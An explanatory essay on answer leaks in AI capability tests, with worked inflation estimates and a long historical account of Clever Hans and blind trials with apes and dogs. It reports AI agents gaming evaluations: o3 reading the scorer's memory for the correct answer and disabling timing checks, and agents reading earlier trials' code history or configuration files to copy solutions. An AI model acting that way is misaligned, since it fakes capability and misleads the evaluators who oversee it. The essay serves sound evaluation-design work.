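# Answer Leaks During AI Capability Tests: Hidden Cues in Files, Links, Conversations and Tool Outputs

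## What an answer leak is and what it does to a score

An answer leak is information that gives away or narrows down the answer during a test of an AI system, and that the test's designers did not mean to provide. The score then overstates what the system can do. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo (2026) tested whether AI systems recover better from a rejected request when the rejection comes with a structured fix. In one task, the system had to adapt a recipe to French cuisine, and the software refused coconut milk. The task file included a note reminding the experimenters that the "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". The test program pasted this note into the text it gave the AI system in every version of the experiment, including the baseline. At first, the baseline scored about the same as the versions with structured fixes. After Canedo removed this leak and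 a second one in the error messages, the baseline trailed by 37 and 40 percentage points on two of the three systems.

The system under test is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more text. Its context is everything it can work from at a given moment, including the instructions, the question, the conversation so far, and any documents. An agent is a model that can also act by writing tool calls, such as a web search or a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out each call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule.

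The harness is the program around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools, records its actions and passes its answer to the scorer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness, which lets the model act. Answers can leak through either one. The transcript is the harness's record of one run, and it contains the prompts, written reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer.

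### Permitted information

Whether something counts as a leak depends on what the score is meant to show. Suppose an agent gets a question from a medical exam, searches the web and finds an article on the disease. The search is part of the skill being tested if the score is meant to show that the agent can research medical questions. But if it is meant to show that the model can reason from symptoms to a diagnosis, the article may supply most of the reasoning the model was supposed to do itself. Even in a test of research skill, an answer copied from a forum post that reproduces the exam question and its answer is not evidence of that skill. This kind of leak, where a search returns material derived from the test itself, is called search-time contamination.

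Anyone making a capability claim should state the permitted information, meaning what the test subject can use and still have its success count as evidence. Jain applies the same idea to programming tests in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Some of these tests measure how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real software project, so the web and the project's history can be part of the task. But when a test uses old bugs with public fixes, the same access lets the agent copy the fix.

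In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a general condition called protocol validity: a score supports a capability claim only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. An agent can therefore obey every rule and still spoil the measurement, because an ordinary search may make the skill unnecessary.

Official evaluators differ on what counts as an answer leak. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use the term "solution contamination" when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. Under CAISI's fuller definition, the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. For example, a programmer with a new bug cannot look up a fix that somebody else will write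 next year. CAISI's *Background* adds that the evaluator's intent determines what counts, and that whether the model understood it was breaking a rule is a separate issue.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating by the model's conduct, as an action that reaches the goal by a shortcut and is either outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. By that definition, the models in the coconut milk test did not cheat, since they only read their own instructions, but their scores were still too high. CAISI's definition is better for finding out what a model can do.

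Sources also disagree about whether a leak matters if the model never uses it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a review rubric that runs from 0 (no leakage) to 3 (the agent demonstrably got the answer and passed because of it), and under this rubric exposure can be a violation even if the model ignores the information. Shao and colleagues hold that an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never uses it. The disagreement is mostly about whether to label the test or the run. A test that leaves the answer in an open folder has a leak even if current models don't look there, and a later model might, but the leak changes the score only when a run uses it.

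### Channels

A channel is a route by which information reaches the test subject. A cue is the particular item that carries the leak: a filename, the message that a programmer attached to a code change or, for the horse Clever Hans, a slight movement of the questioner's head. The main channels in tests of AI models are:

- Filenames and file properties. A folder of X-rays may have the diagnosis in its name, or all the positive cases may share a date or an image size.
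- Links. A web address can contain the benchmark's name, a question number or the answer itself, so a list of search results can leak before the agent opens a single page.
- The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the harness places ahead of the task. An author's private notes on the correct answer can end up here, as can a worked example that happens to be one of the test items.
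- Earlier turns and memory. Someone mentions the answer earlier in the conversation, or notes from a previous attempt carry over into a new one.
- Tool outputs and error messages. In Canedo's second leak, error messages named the brand or the exact quantity that would pass.
- Leftover files. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of code changes from previous trials, and CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string in a configuration file.
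- The network. An agent with internet access can find a published walkthrough, a copy of the benchmark, or a newer version of the software in which somebody has already fixed the bug.

Files, links, conversations and tool outputs overlap as sources of leaks, since a link usually arrives as the output of a tool, and a check that covers only one or two of them is of little use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on whether models can build and improve AI agents, scans everything the agent can see (the files, the record of calls to the model and the event log) for strings that may indicate a leak. The scan produced 348 hits over seven tasks, and human readers found no real leak among them. Some of the hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they made up themselves. The false alarms are not surprising, because the designers tuned the scan to over-trigger.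 A more serious weakness is that a string search cannot find a cue that nobody thought to list.

### Training contamination, grader gaming and test awareness

Training contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model has the answer before the test starts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, answered it and then wrote out the next problems in the test, in order. Two other recent models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, counting only problems where the full question, its context and the reference answer all matched. No harness could have prevented this. A solution can also leak during a test, as CAISI points out, even if the questions are newer than the model.

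A closed-book run, with no web or file access, shows how much a model can answer without retrieval. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tried this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions from memory, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues discuss this result as "internal leakage" but also attribute it to the growing breadth of what models know. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because a model that has read the right obscure article and a model that has read the answer key will both get the question right. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* treats training contamination as a special case of leakage. CAISI keeps it separate, which seems more practical, because closing a leak in the test doesn't remove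 answers the model learned in training.

Grader gaming means passing the automatic scorer's check without doing the task, and it doesn't require a leaked answer. For example, if the task is to exploit a particular flaw in a server, a model might pass by flooding the server until it crashes.

Some cases involve both an answer leak and grader gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scorer compared the kernel's output with a correct answer and timed the kernel. The code o3 submitted searched the memory of the running scoring program, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it, which is an answer leak. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast,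 which is grader gaming. The two problems need different fixes, because computing the correct answer in a separate process would block the first trick but not the second.

A model's awareness of being tested can change what it does, but this differs from an answer leak because the awareness contains no answer. In a case from Jain, an agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. It could not reproduce the bug because the test machine had a later copy of jq that already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the existing fix instead of working one out. The leak is whatever fix was available to find, not the inference that prompted the search. *AppSci-Bench* checks for leaks and separately checks that the agent does not recognise which benchmark a task came from.

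### How much a leak adds

Let *p* be the share of items that leaked, *a* the accuracy on those items with the leak, *b* the accuracy on the same items without it, and *u* the accuracy on all the other items. The published score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*. With the leak closed it would be *pb* + (1 − *p*)*u*, provided that closing it changes nothing for the other items. Subtracting one from the other gives

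inflation = *p* × (*a* − *b*)

or in words, the share of leaked items times the difference that the leak makes on those items. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, of which 34 leak (3.4%). If the model gets 95% of the 34 right with the leak and would get 25% right without it, the leak is worth 0.034 × 0.70 = 0.0238, or about 2.4 percentage points.

Counting ignored leaks as leaks raises *p* and lowers the average gain per item, but their product stays the same.

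Shao and colleagues define the "Mislead gap" as the score on a task with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Across their paired comparisons, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is a full score. These gaps apply only to the affected tasks, so a gap of 1.00 on one task in a hundred raises the whole benchmark score by one percentage point.

A published result contains *p*, if someone has gone through the transcripts, as well as *a* and *u*, but not *b*. Using *u* in place of *b* can be misleading, as figures from Pang and colleagues show. They measured open-source search agents that do well on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, before and after blocking benchmark websites and restricting access to files. The accuracy on the other items and the inflation below are calculated from their figures.

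| Agent | Leaked runs (*p*) | With leak (*a*) | Same items, leak closed (*b*) | Other items (*u*) | *p* × (*a* − *b*), points | Reported drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 59.8% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
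| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Agents-A1, the leaked questions were harder than the rest, so using *u* for *b* would give an inflation estimate of 3.6 points, almost a third below the true figure. For Apodex-mini, they were easier, and the same substitution would give 0.6 points when the true figure is below 0.2. Both patterns make sense, because an agent searches longer on a hard question and so has more chances to come across the answer key, while a well-known question may be easy and also have more copies online.

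The remedy is a sealed run, which repeats the test with the suspected channel closed and everything else unchanged. But blocking a website can also remove permitted pages, and then accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the leak.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare scores on different groups of questions, which they say they assume are equally hard. They report inflation of up to 4% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. That matches the gap between their agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a benchmark or question bank. But they found that an explicit answer reached the agent on only three of the 149. Even if the agent would otherwise have missed all three, they add at most 2.0 points. The rest has to come from leaks that the detector missed,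 pages or links that helped without giving the answer, or easier questions among the other 72.

A high leak rate can also go with almost no inflation. On 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The two-point difference could be chance, and search may have helped in legitimate ways too, but the leak could add little because the model could already answer nearly everything without search. Training contamination is an obvious possible explanation for that, since the exam set has been online for years.

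## Clever Hans: how a horse's arithmetic was traced to its questioners

Psychologists in Berlin encountered an answer leak in 1904 while testing a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907) describes what visitors saw in von Osten's courtyard and how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out where the answers came from.

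Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, and nodded or shook his head for yes or no. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, named the day of the week for a given date, and spelled words using a table that assigned each letter a row number and a place number. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

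Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten charged no fee and Hans also answered strangers while his master was away. One of them, the zoologist Schillings, arrived as a sceptic, got correct answers himself, and was soon bringing new guests every day.

### What the 1904 commission looked for

A commission of thirteen men examined Hans in September 1904, among them the circus manager Paul Busch, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They asked only whether the questioner was using tricks, meaning deliberate signals. Busch watched von Osten's whole body while each of the other observers watched one part of it, and none of them saw a signal. Their report cleared von Osten of trickery and also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not claimed.

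The observers could rule out only signals they would have recognised. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected a faint whisper through the nose, if anything, and could not believe that a horse would see a movement Busch had missed.

The commission's controls also failed to rule out cues from people other than von Osten. In one series von Osten stood bent over behind another questioner, where the horse could not see him. Hans still made very few errors, but the new questioner knew the answers too. In another series Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who had not heard the number, then came in and told Hans to do a calculation with it. In five such tests Hans nearly always tapped the starting number instead of the result. The commission attributed this partly to Schillings's instructions, since he had twice told the horse to repeat the number. Pfungst thought, though he would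 not commit himself, that somebody present might still have had the number in mind and that Hans was responding to that person, which would mean the commission had seen the leak without recognizing it.

### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague, Erich von Hornbostel, began their own experiments in October, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. They started with blind trials, in which nobody who could give the horse a cue knew the right answer. Pfungst alternated these with trials in which the questioner did know it, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or uncooperative horse.

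To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| Task | Correct, questioner ignorant | Correct, questioner informed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
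| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Over the three tasks together, that makes about 7 correct answers out of 92 against 84 out of 87.

In the spelling test, Pfungst learned the table positions of only two letters, *a* and *s*, before asking for "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". This let him compare Hans's answers for letters whose positions he knew with those for letters whose positions he didn't. Hans got *a* and *s* right and every other letter wrong.

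Hans did better in one series, giving the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates although the questioner did not know the answers. But his keeper was standing nearby and said he knew the weekdays for those four dates. When the experimenters chose more remote dates, the correct answers stopped. So keeping the answer from the questioner isn't enough, because anyone else the subject can see may be supplying it.

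Von Osten said that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and that the horse then lost respect for that person and played jokes. The blind trials cannot refute this explanation by themselves.

### Blinders, screens and distance

The next task was to find how the cue reached Hans. Von Osten believed the horse could hear a question that somebody only spoke inwardly, and he had experiments to prove it. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, and every answer right in 28 trials with the sound supposedly getting through. Pfungst repeated both versions and got correct answers with the sound "blocked" too, even when he did not ask the question inwardly at all. He attributed von Osten's results to von Osten's expectations. Von Osten was himself the source of the cue, so a trial he expected to fail was likely to fail.

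Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, 15 centimetres square, and stood where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans strained to see him, so Pfungst had to record some trials as undecided.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Large blinders | Small blinders |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6% of 35 correct | 24% of 25 correct |
| Undecided | 18% of 11 correct | 72% of 39 correct |
| Yes | 89% of 56 correct | 82% of 44 correct |

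The small blinders, an earlier attempt, did not fully block Hans's view. Counting the undecided trials as trials without sight, as von Osten did, gives Hans a score of about 53% with his eyes supposedly covered. Schillings got 50% with the same equipment. Anyone relying on these results alone would have wrongly concluded that the horse did not need to see.

The questioner knew when the blinders kept Hans from seeing him, so his expectations could have affected those results too. But von Osten expected Hans to succeed, which would have favored correct answers. According to Stumpf, he flew into a rage at the horse when Hans failed the first blinder tests.

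Hiding the questioner's face behind a slate gave confusing results at first. Hans answered correctly when Pfungst held the slate himself but failed every time somebody else held it for him. It later turned out that raising a placard was enough to stop the horse tapping, so raising the slate could itself give Hans the cue to stop. When canvas separated von Osten from the horse, Hans failed the tests completely.

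Hans's accuracy also depended on how far away the questioner stood. In 70 trials, most of them with von Osten asking, Hans was accurate up to 3.5 metres. He got a third of the answers right between 4 and 4.5 metres, and none beyond that. Von Osten thought he was helping with a hearing test.

### Other questioners

About forty people got some response from Hans, but only von Osten and Schillings could get reliable responses until Pfungst learned how. When Pfungst asked questions whose answers were known to a group of twenty people but not to him, Hans got 2 out of 21 right. When Stumpf and Pfungst stood side by side and each thought of a number, Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten trials.

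Practice raised the scores by improving the questioner, not the horse. Pfungst's success rate with the number 7 rose from 53% in the first half of his trials to 96% in the second, while von Osten's results stayed at around 90% over the same weeks. If Hans had been getting better at numbers, both men's results should have improved.

### The movement that stopped the horse

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. The questioner grew tenser as he counted the taps. At the expected number he relaxed and his head jerked up a little, and Hans swung his foot back. None of the questioners knew they were doing this, and Pfungst noticed it in himself only after seeing it in von Osten.

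The errors fit this account well. In one session of 31 trials, Schillings concentrated hard. Hans got 87% right, and every wrong answer was one tap short. In a second session of 40 trials, Schillings was nervous and distracted. Hans got 40% right, and another 40% of his answers were one tap too long. Poor arithmetic would not explain why the direction of the errors changed with the questioner's state of mind.

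Two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner and the horse to check that the questioner's head moved before the horse's hoof. With Schillings and Pfungst as questioners, the head moved first in 74% to 100% of the timings, depending on the series. The results for von Osten were much less consistent. The horse moved first in all of Stumpf's first eight timings, and in his next 27 the head moved first in 48% and the horse in 22%. Pfungst attributed this to lack of practice at spotting a movement that he later estimated at no more than a fifth of a millimetre. His explanation is plausible, but von Osten's timings alone would be weak evidence that the head moved first.

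Pfungst got much better evidence by making the movement on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly while keeping his body upright, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Questioners leaned further forward when they expected a large number, and this made Hans tap faster. That accounts for one of his most admired habits, hurrying through large numbers as though he knew he had a long way to go.

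### Pfungst takes the horse's place

The head jerk might still have been a habit peculiar to von Osten and Schillings, so Pfungst tested 25 people in the laboratory, one at a time. Each stood beside him and thought hard of a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw the jerk. All but two made the movement, and none worked out what he was watching for. In one trial he stopped at 3 after seeing a slight jerk. The other person had been thinking of 4 and, without having seen Pfungst's note, wrote that the tension had been too great to get beyond 3.

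He also asked twelve people to think of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and guessed the word correctly in 73% of 350 trials by watching for tiny movements of their heads and eyes. Levers attached to four people's heads recorded an average jerk of one millimetre at the end of counting. His own reaction time was about 0.3 seconds, the same as his estimate for the horse.

Two of the four people recorded knew something about the movements, and they became harder to read as the sessions went on. Pfungst's success rate with one of them fell from 73% to 20%. He thought they had tensed up for fear of spoiling the result.

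### Removing, unlinking and planting a cue

Pfungst did three different things to the cue, and none of them would have been enough without the others.

Blinders that blocked Hans's view of the questioner were in effect a sealed run. They showed that he needed to see the questioner to answer correctly, but not that he was getting the answer that way, because a horse that could add might still refuse to work without a person in view. Discomfort is a less likely explanation for his failures, since he scored 89% in the same blinders whenever he could see past them.

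In the blind trials, Hans could see the questioner as usual, and the questioner still leaned forward and straightened up, but no longer at the right number. This shows that the correct answer had been coming from a person. A blind trial is a good place to start because it works even if nobody has guessed what the cue is, but for the same reason it cannot identify the channel.

Each result also answers a possible objection to the other. Hans's failures in the blind trials can't be explained just by contempt for ignorant questioners, as von Osten could claim, since Hans also failed while wearing blinders when the questioner knew the answer. A need for company wouldn't account for both results either, because he had company in the blind trials and still failed.

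Pfungst showed that the movement was enough to produce the answer by making it deliberately. After asking for 13, he stayed bent over until Hans had tapped 20 times, and Hans gave 20 as his answer. This can be called a swapped-cue test, in which the tester makes the suspected cue point to a wrong answer and sees whether the subject follows it. The result doesn't show whether Hans normally relied on the cue, since a horse that could count might also have learned to obey a signal. Ruling that out requires both the blind trials and the evidence that ordinary questioners make the movement without meaning to. Researchers have since used blind trials with apes and dogs, and have planted answers in tests of AI models.

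These results are easily confused. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6% as Hans's score when von Osten did not know the answers. In the book, 6% is the score when the questioner knew the answers but Hans could not see the questioner.

### What the experiments leave open

Hans's supporters emphasized the times when he was right and his questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell, for example, asked him the date believing it to be the 7th, and Hans correctly tapped 8. Pfungst found only seven such cases in all the records. He thought the questioner had made two mistakes that cancelled out, having the wrong number in mind and moving a tap or two late, though he had too little information to explain three of the cases this way. Still, errors of one tap were common, so a few accidentally correct answers are to be expected over months of questions,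 and they do little to offset 85 failures in 92 blind trials.

Some results rest on a dozen trials and others on a hundred, and the tests took place in bad weather, with crowds outside and an owner who kept interrupting. Those present also had to judge whether Hans had seen past his blinders, presumably knowing whether his answer was right. These problems don't come close to explaining a gap of about 90 percentage points, but they make the smaller percentages less reliable. Von Osten withdrew the horse when he learned the results, so several series remained unfinished. The laboratory work extended the finding to other questioners, but Hans was the only horse tested.

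Stumpf argued that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought in Hans, hoofed animals and those below them were probably incapable of it. Pfungst was more careful about generalizing from Hans. He doubted that any method would have taught a horse to think, but pointed out that Hans was a domesticated animal leading an unnatural life, and that nobody had yet proposed a suitable test for conceptual thought in animals.

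His caution seems right, because the lessons had never required Hans to count. Hans got a carrot whenever he stopped tapping at the right moment, and he could do that by watching the questioner. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

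## Blind tests of apes and dogs after Clever Hans

After Hans, a chimpanzee named Basso at the Frankfurt zoo answered sums by picking out numbered cards. The psychologist Karl Marbe confirmed that the answers were usually right. Basso's trainer did not believe that a chimpanzee could do arithmetic and thought Basso was reading his mind. Marbe asked him to think of wrong answers while setting a series of problems, and Basso kept choosing the numbers the trainer had in mind. This showed that the answers came from the trainer, but the test did not identify which movement or glance gave them away. Marbe published the case in 1917, and the psychologist R. Allen Gardner retold it in a 2005 article, whose abstract is in Friends of Washoe's *R. Allen and Beatrix T. Gardner Bibliography*.

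Comparative psychology, which studies the minds of different species, has since built up controls for several other kinds of cue.

### Keeping the answer from the tester

As a graduate student, the psychologist Michael Beran handed out treats to chimpanzees that were learning to match numerals to dots on a computer screen. He was first told never to look at the screen while they worked, because he couldn't cue them if he didn't know how they were doing. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) gives the general rule that anyone who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. One person can prepare the trial without seeing what the animal does, while another watches the animal without knowing what it should do. Equipment can also block cues. The Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, from the 1930s, let the experimenter watch a monkey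 without being seen by it.

Beran wrote in frustration after reviewing yet another manuscript in which one person set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the result. He complained that too many such papers were getting through peer review. Some authors assured readers that the experimenter had looked straight ahead and given no feedback, but Beran replied that nobody can know this about themselves, which was also Pfungst's experience. Others said that people test children the same way, but he thought those studies had the same flaw. He gave no count of the papers and named no research team, so his article is one experienced reviewer's impression and not a measure of how common the problem is. He said that even a few such papers do damage because many animal studies use only a handful of subjects and nobody repeats them.

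In a double-blind test, neither the person with the subject nor the person scoring knows the right answer. R. Allen Gardner and Beatrix Gardner, who had taught a chimpanzee named Washoe signs from American Sign Language, published such a test in 1984. They projected colour slides onto a screen that the chimpanzee could see but the human observers could not. One observer stayed in the room and asked the questions, while a second worked from another room, and neither could see the other's answers. The four chimpanzees were between four and six years old and had grown up among people who signed to them. According to the abstract in the Friends of Washoe bibliography, most of their signs correctly named the slides, and the observers agreed on which signs the chimpanzees had made, both when the signs were correct and when they were not.

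A chimpanzee's signing can be vague, and a hopeful observer who knows the answer may see it in an ambiguous gesture. These observers did not know the answers, and they still read the same wrong signs. The errors also depended on the shape of the gesture and the category of the object in the picture, as one would expect from an animal that was naming what it saw and sometimes got it wrong.

### What the film of Nim showed

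Researchers on several ape-language projects in the 1970s claimed that their animals combined signs by grammatical rules, a much greater achievement than naming a picture. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tested this claim with a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim learned 125 signs, and his teachers recorded 19,203 combinations of two or more signs over about a year and a half. The order of the signs looked far from random. In two-sign combinations, "more" came first 974 times and second only 124 times.

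Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, first tested whether a favourite position for each sign could explain Nim's combinations. They used these position habits to predict how often each combination should occur, but the predictions had almost no correlation with the real frequencies, so grammar seemed to be the remaining explanation. Then they went through three and a half hours of videotape and compared Nim's signing with published figures for young children talking to adults.

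| Share of all utterances | Nim | Children at a similar stage |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the adult's utterance without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
| Only repeated what the adult had just signed or said | about 34% | 18% |
| Repeated part of it and added something new | 7% | 21% |

(Terrace and colleagues report the 34% as 39% of the utterances in the first row.) Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 425 of 585 utterances, usually because he had interrupted. A series of photographs of Nim signing "me hug cat" shows his teacher signing "you" as he signed "me" and "who?" as he signed "cat". Neither the teachers nor the visitors who were fluent in sign language had noticed how much of Nim's signing depended on his teachers' signing.

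The team then looked at films of other apes. One film of Washoe contained 35 multi-sign sequences, and all followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. In the best-known example, "baby in my drink", the teacher had pointed to a doll and then to the cup that held it.

Film analysis is weaker evidence than a blind trial because nobody removes the cue to see whether the animal still succeeds. Most of the children's utterances also followed an adult's, as they must in any conversation. The amount of plain repetition is stronger evidence, especially since it fell to 2% in the children as they grew, while Nim's utterances got no longer over 19 months. These findings do not undermine the Gardners' slide test, because the questioner did not know what was on the screen and so could not have prompted the name.

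Other ape-language researchers objected that Terrace's own methods had produced the imitation. One letter to The New York Review of Books suggested a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Thomas Bever, one of Terrace's co-authors, had written before the project began that chimpanzee studies had shown "literally, nothing" about language. In a later exchange in the same magazine, Terrace wrote that he had seen only anecdotal evidence that apes take turns in conversation. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager had found that Nim signed spontaneously far more often in conversation than in formal training.

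Experiments also provide evidence of turn-taking. In a 2000 study, a person responded to Washoe and three other chimpanzees in one of four fixed ways, such as an off-topic question or a negative statement, and the chimpanzees' next signs depended on the response. In a 2002 study, chimpanzees signed 98% of the time to a person who faced them, but tried to get his attention with sounds if his back was turned. So the critics seem right that drills made Nim look more imitative than he was. But replying appropriately doesn't require grammar, so Terrace's main conclusion that the recordings contained no good evidence of sentences still holds.

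### New pictures and new mixtures

A subject can pass a blind test by memorising the items. To prevent this, the Gardners showed each slide only once, so a chimpanzee had to apply the sign for "dog" to a picture it had not yet seen in the test. This is a transfer trial, which checks whether a skill carries over to new material.

*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) gives several examples of why such trials are necessary. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further trials showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular situations, not the general idea of a match. In a 2008 study, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures but switched to a matching rule when there were up to 768. The task was the same, so the number of pictures determined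 which ability the experimenters were measuring.

Changing the material can also introduce a new cue. In 2000, Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could tell how many shapes a picture contained. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. But if the total area stayed constant, pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so a monkey could succeed by comparing shape sizes. The experimenters used seven sets of pictures, each meant to block a different way of succeeding without a sense of number.

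A failed transfer trial doesn't have to mean that the original success wasn't real. *Canine Olfaction*, a review of research on dogs' sense of smell, cites an experiment with dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When the dogs were tested on four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of them missed at least one. They could presumably smell the pure chemical well, but a certificate based on that ability would overstate their usefulness at an airport.

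### Smells that give away the answer

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a dog or an ape understands pointing. The tester hides food under one of two cups, points to that cup, and lets the animal choose. The smell of the food is an answer leak, so the tester can put inaccessible food in both cups to make them smell alike. The tester can also run some trials without pointing. An animal that still finds the food more often than chance would predict must be getting the answer some other way.

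A detection dog in a test should find the target by its smell, not by the smell of the person who hid it. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes an Oregon court case in which a defence expert argued that a drug dog could have passed its certification test by tracking whoever had placed the drugs. Another witness said that the handlers did not know where the drugs were, and that the people who hid them wore gloves and walked through many parts of the test area so that the dog could not just go to the most recently disturbed spot. The court accepted the dog's evidence.

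Dogs tested earlier can also leave cues. In scent line-ups, where a dog matches a smell from a crime to one of several samples, researchers remove saliva from the stations in case the next dog responds to it. Gloves could also become a cue if a dog learns to associate their smell with the target. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, put plastic gloves in a room with no target, which would reveal whether a dog had learned to search for gloves.

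### Handlers who were wrong about the scent

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) misled dog handlers about hidden scents and recorded what their dogs did. Eighteen certified teams, trained to find drugs, explosives or both, searched each of four rooms in a church twice. The experimenters told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked a scent's location in two of the rooms, but no room contained a target scent. One room had red paper, another had hidden decoys (sausages and tennis balls) to attract the dogs, a third had the paper and decoys in the same place, and the fourth had neither.

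The correct number of alerts was therefore zero, but the handlers reported 225, with at least one in 85% of the searches. Only one team made no mistakes. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four conditions, but their locations differed. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported alerts more often at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper drew more alerts than the sausages and tennis balls did. The paper meant something only to the handlers, so they must have influenced where the alerts were reported.

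How the handlers influenced the results is less clear. Beran took the study as proof that handlers' beliefs affected what the dogs did, but this goes a little too far. The observers recorded the alerts that handlers reported without judging whether the dog had really given one, and nobody filmed the searches. Some dogs may have responded to a handler who slowed down near the paper, and some handlers may have seen an alert that never happened. Lit, a former dog handler herself, told UC Davis (2011) that someone should repeat the study with video.

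Dog trainer Mark Rispoli of the California Narcotic and Explosive Canine Association called the study "worthless" in *Study: Police K-9s Can be Misled by Handlers* (2011) and said that the teams "couldn't possibly win". However, a team could win by reporting nothing, and one team did.

Ensminger and Papet have better objections. On each day of testing, an experimenter had briefly put containers of well-wrapped marijuana and gunpowder inside every room to make the story convincing. The gunpowder weighed about 170 grams, while trainers often use ten or less, so the dogs may have smelled traces. The experiment also had no comparison room that the containers had never entered. This weakens the total of 225, since some of those alerts could have been responses to a faint smell. A faint smell doesn't explain why the alerts clustered at the red paper, unless the paper itself carried it.

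DeChant and colleagues tested 20 professional detection teams and 39 sport detection teams in conditions closer to ordinary work. The teams had three areas to search, and the third contained no target. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. The other half did not know how many targets there were. Sport teams without this information searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than sport teams with it, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often, but false alerts were no more common. Overall, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert in the empty area.

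The information barely changed what the handlers believed, so this result doesn't contradict the church experiment. In a survey afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations of finding something in the third area. Two of the eight informed sport handlers who had already found both targets, and so should have known that nothing was left, still called an alert.

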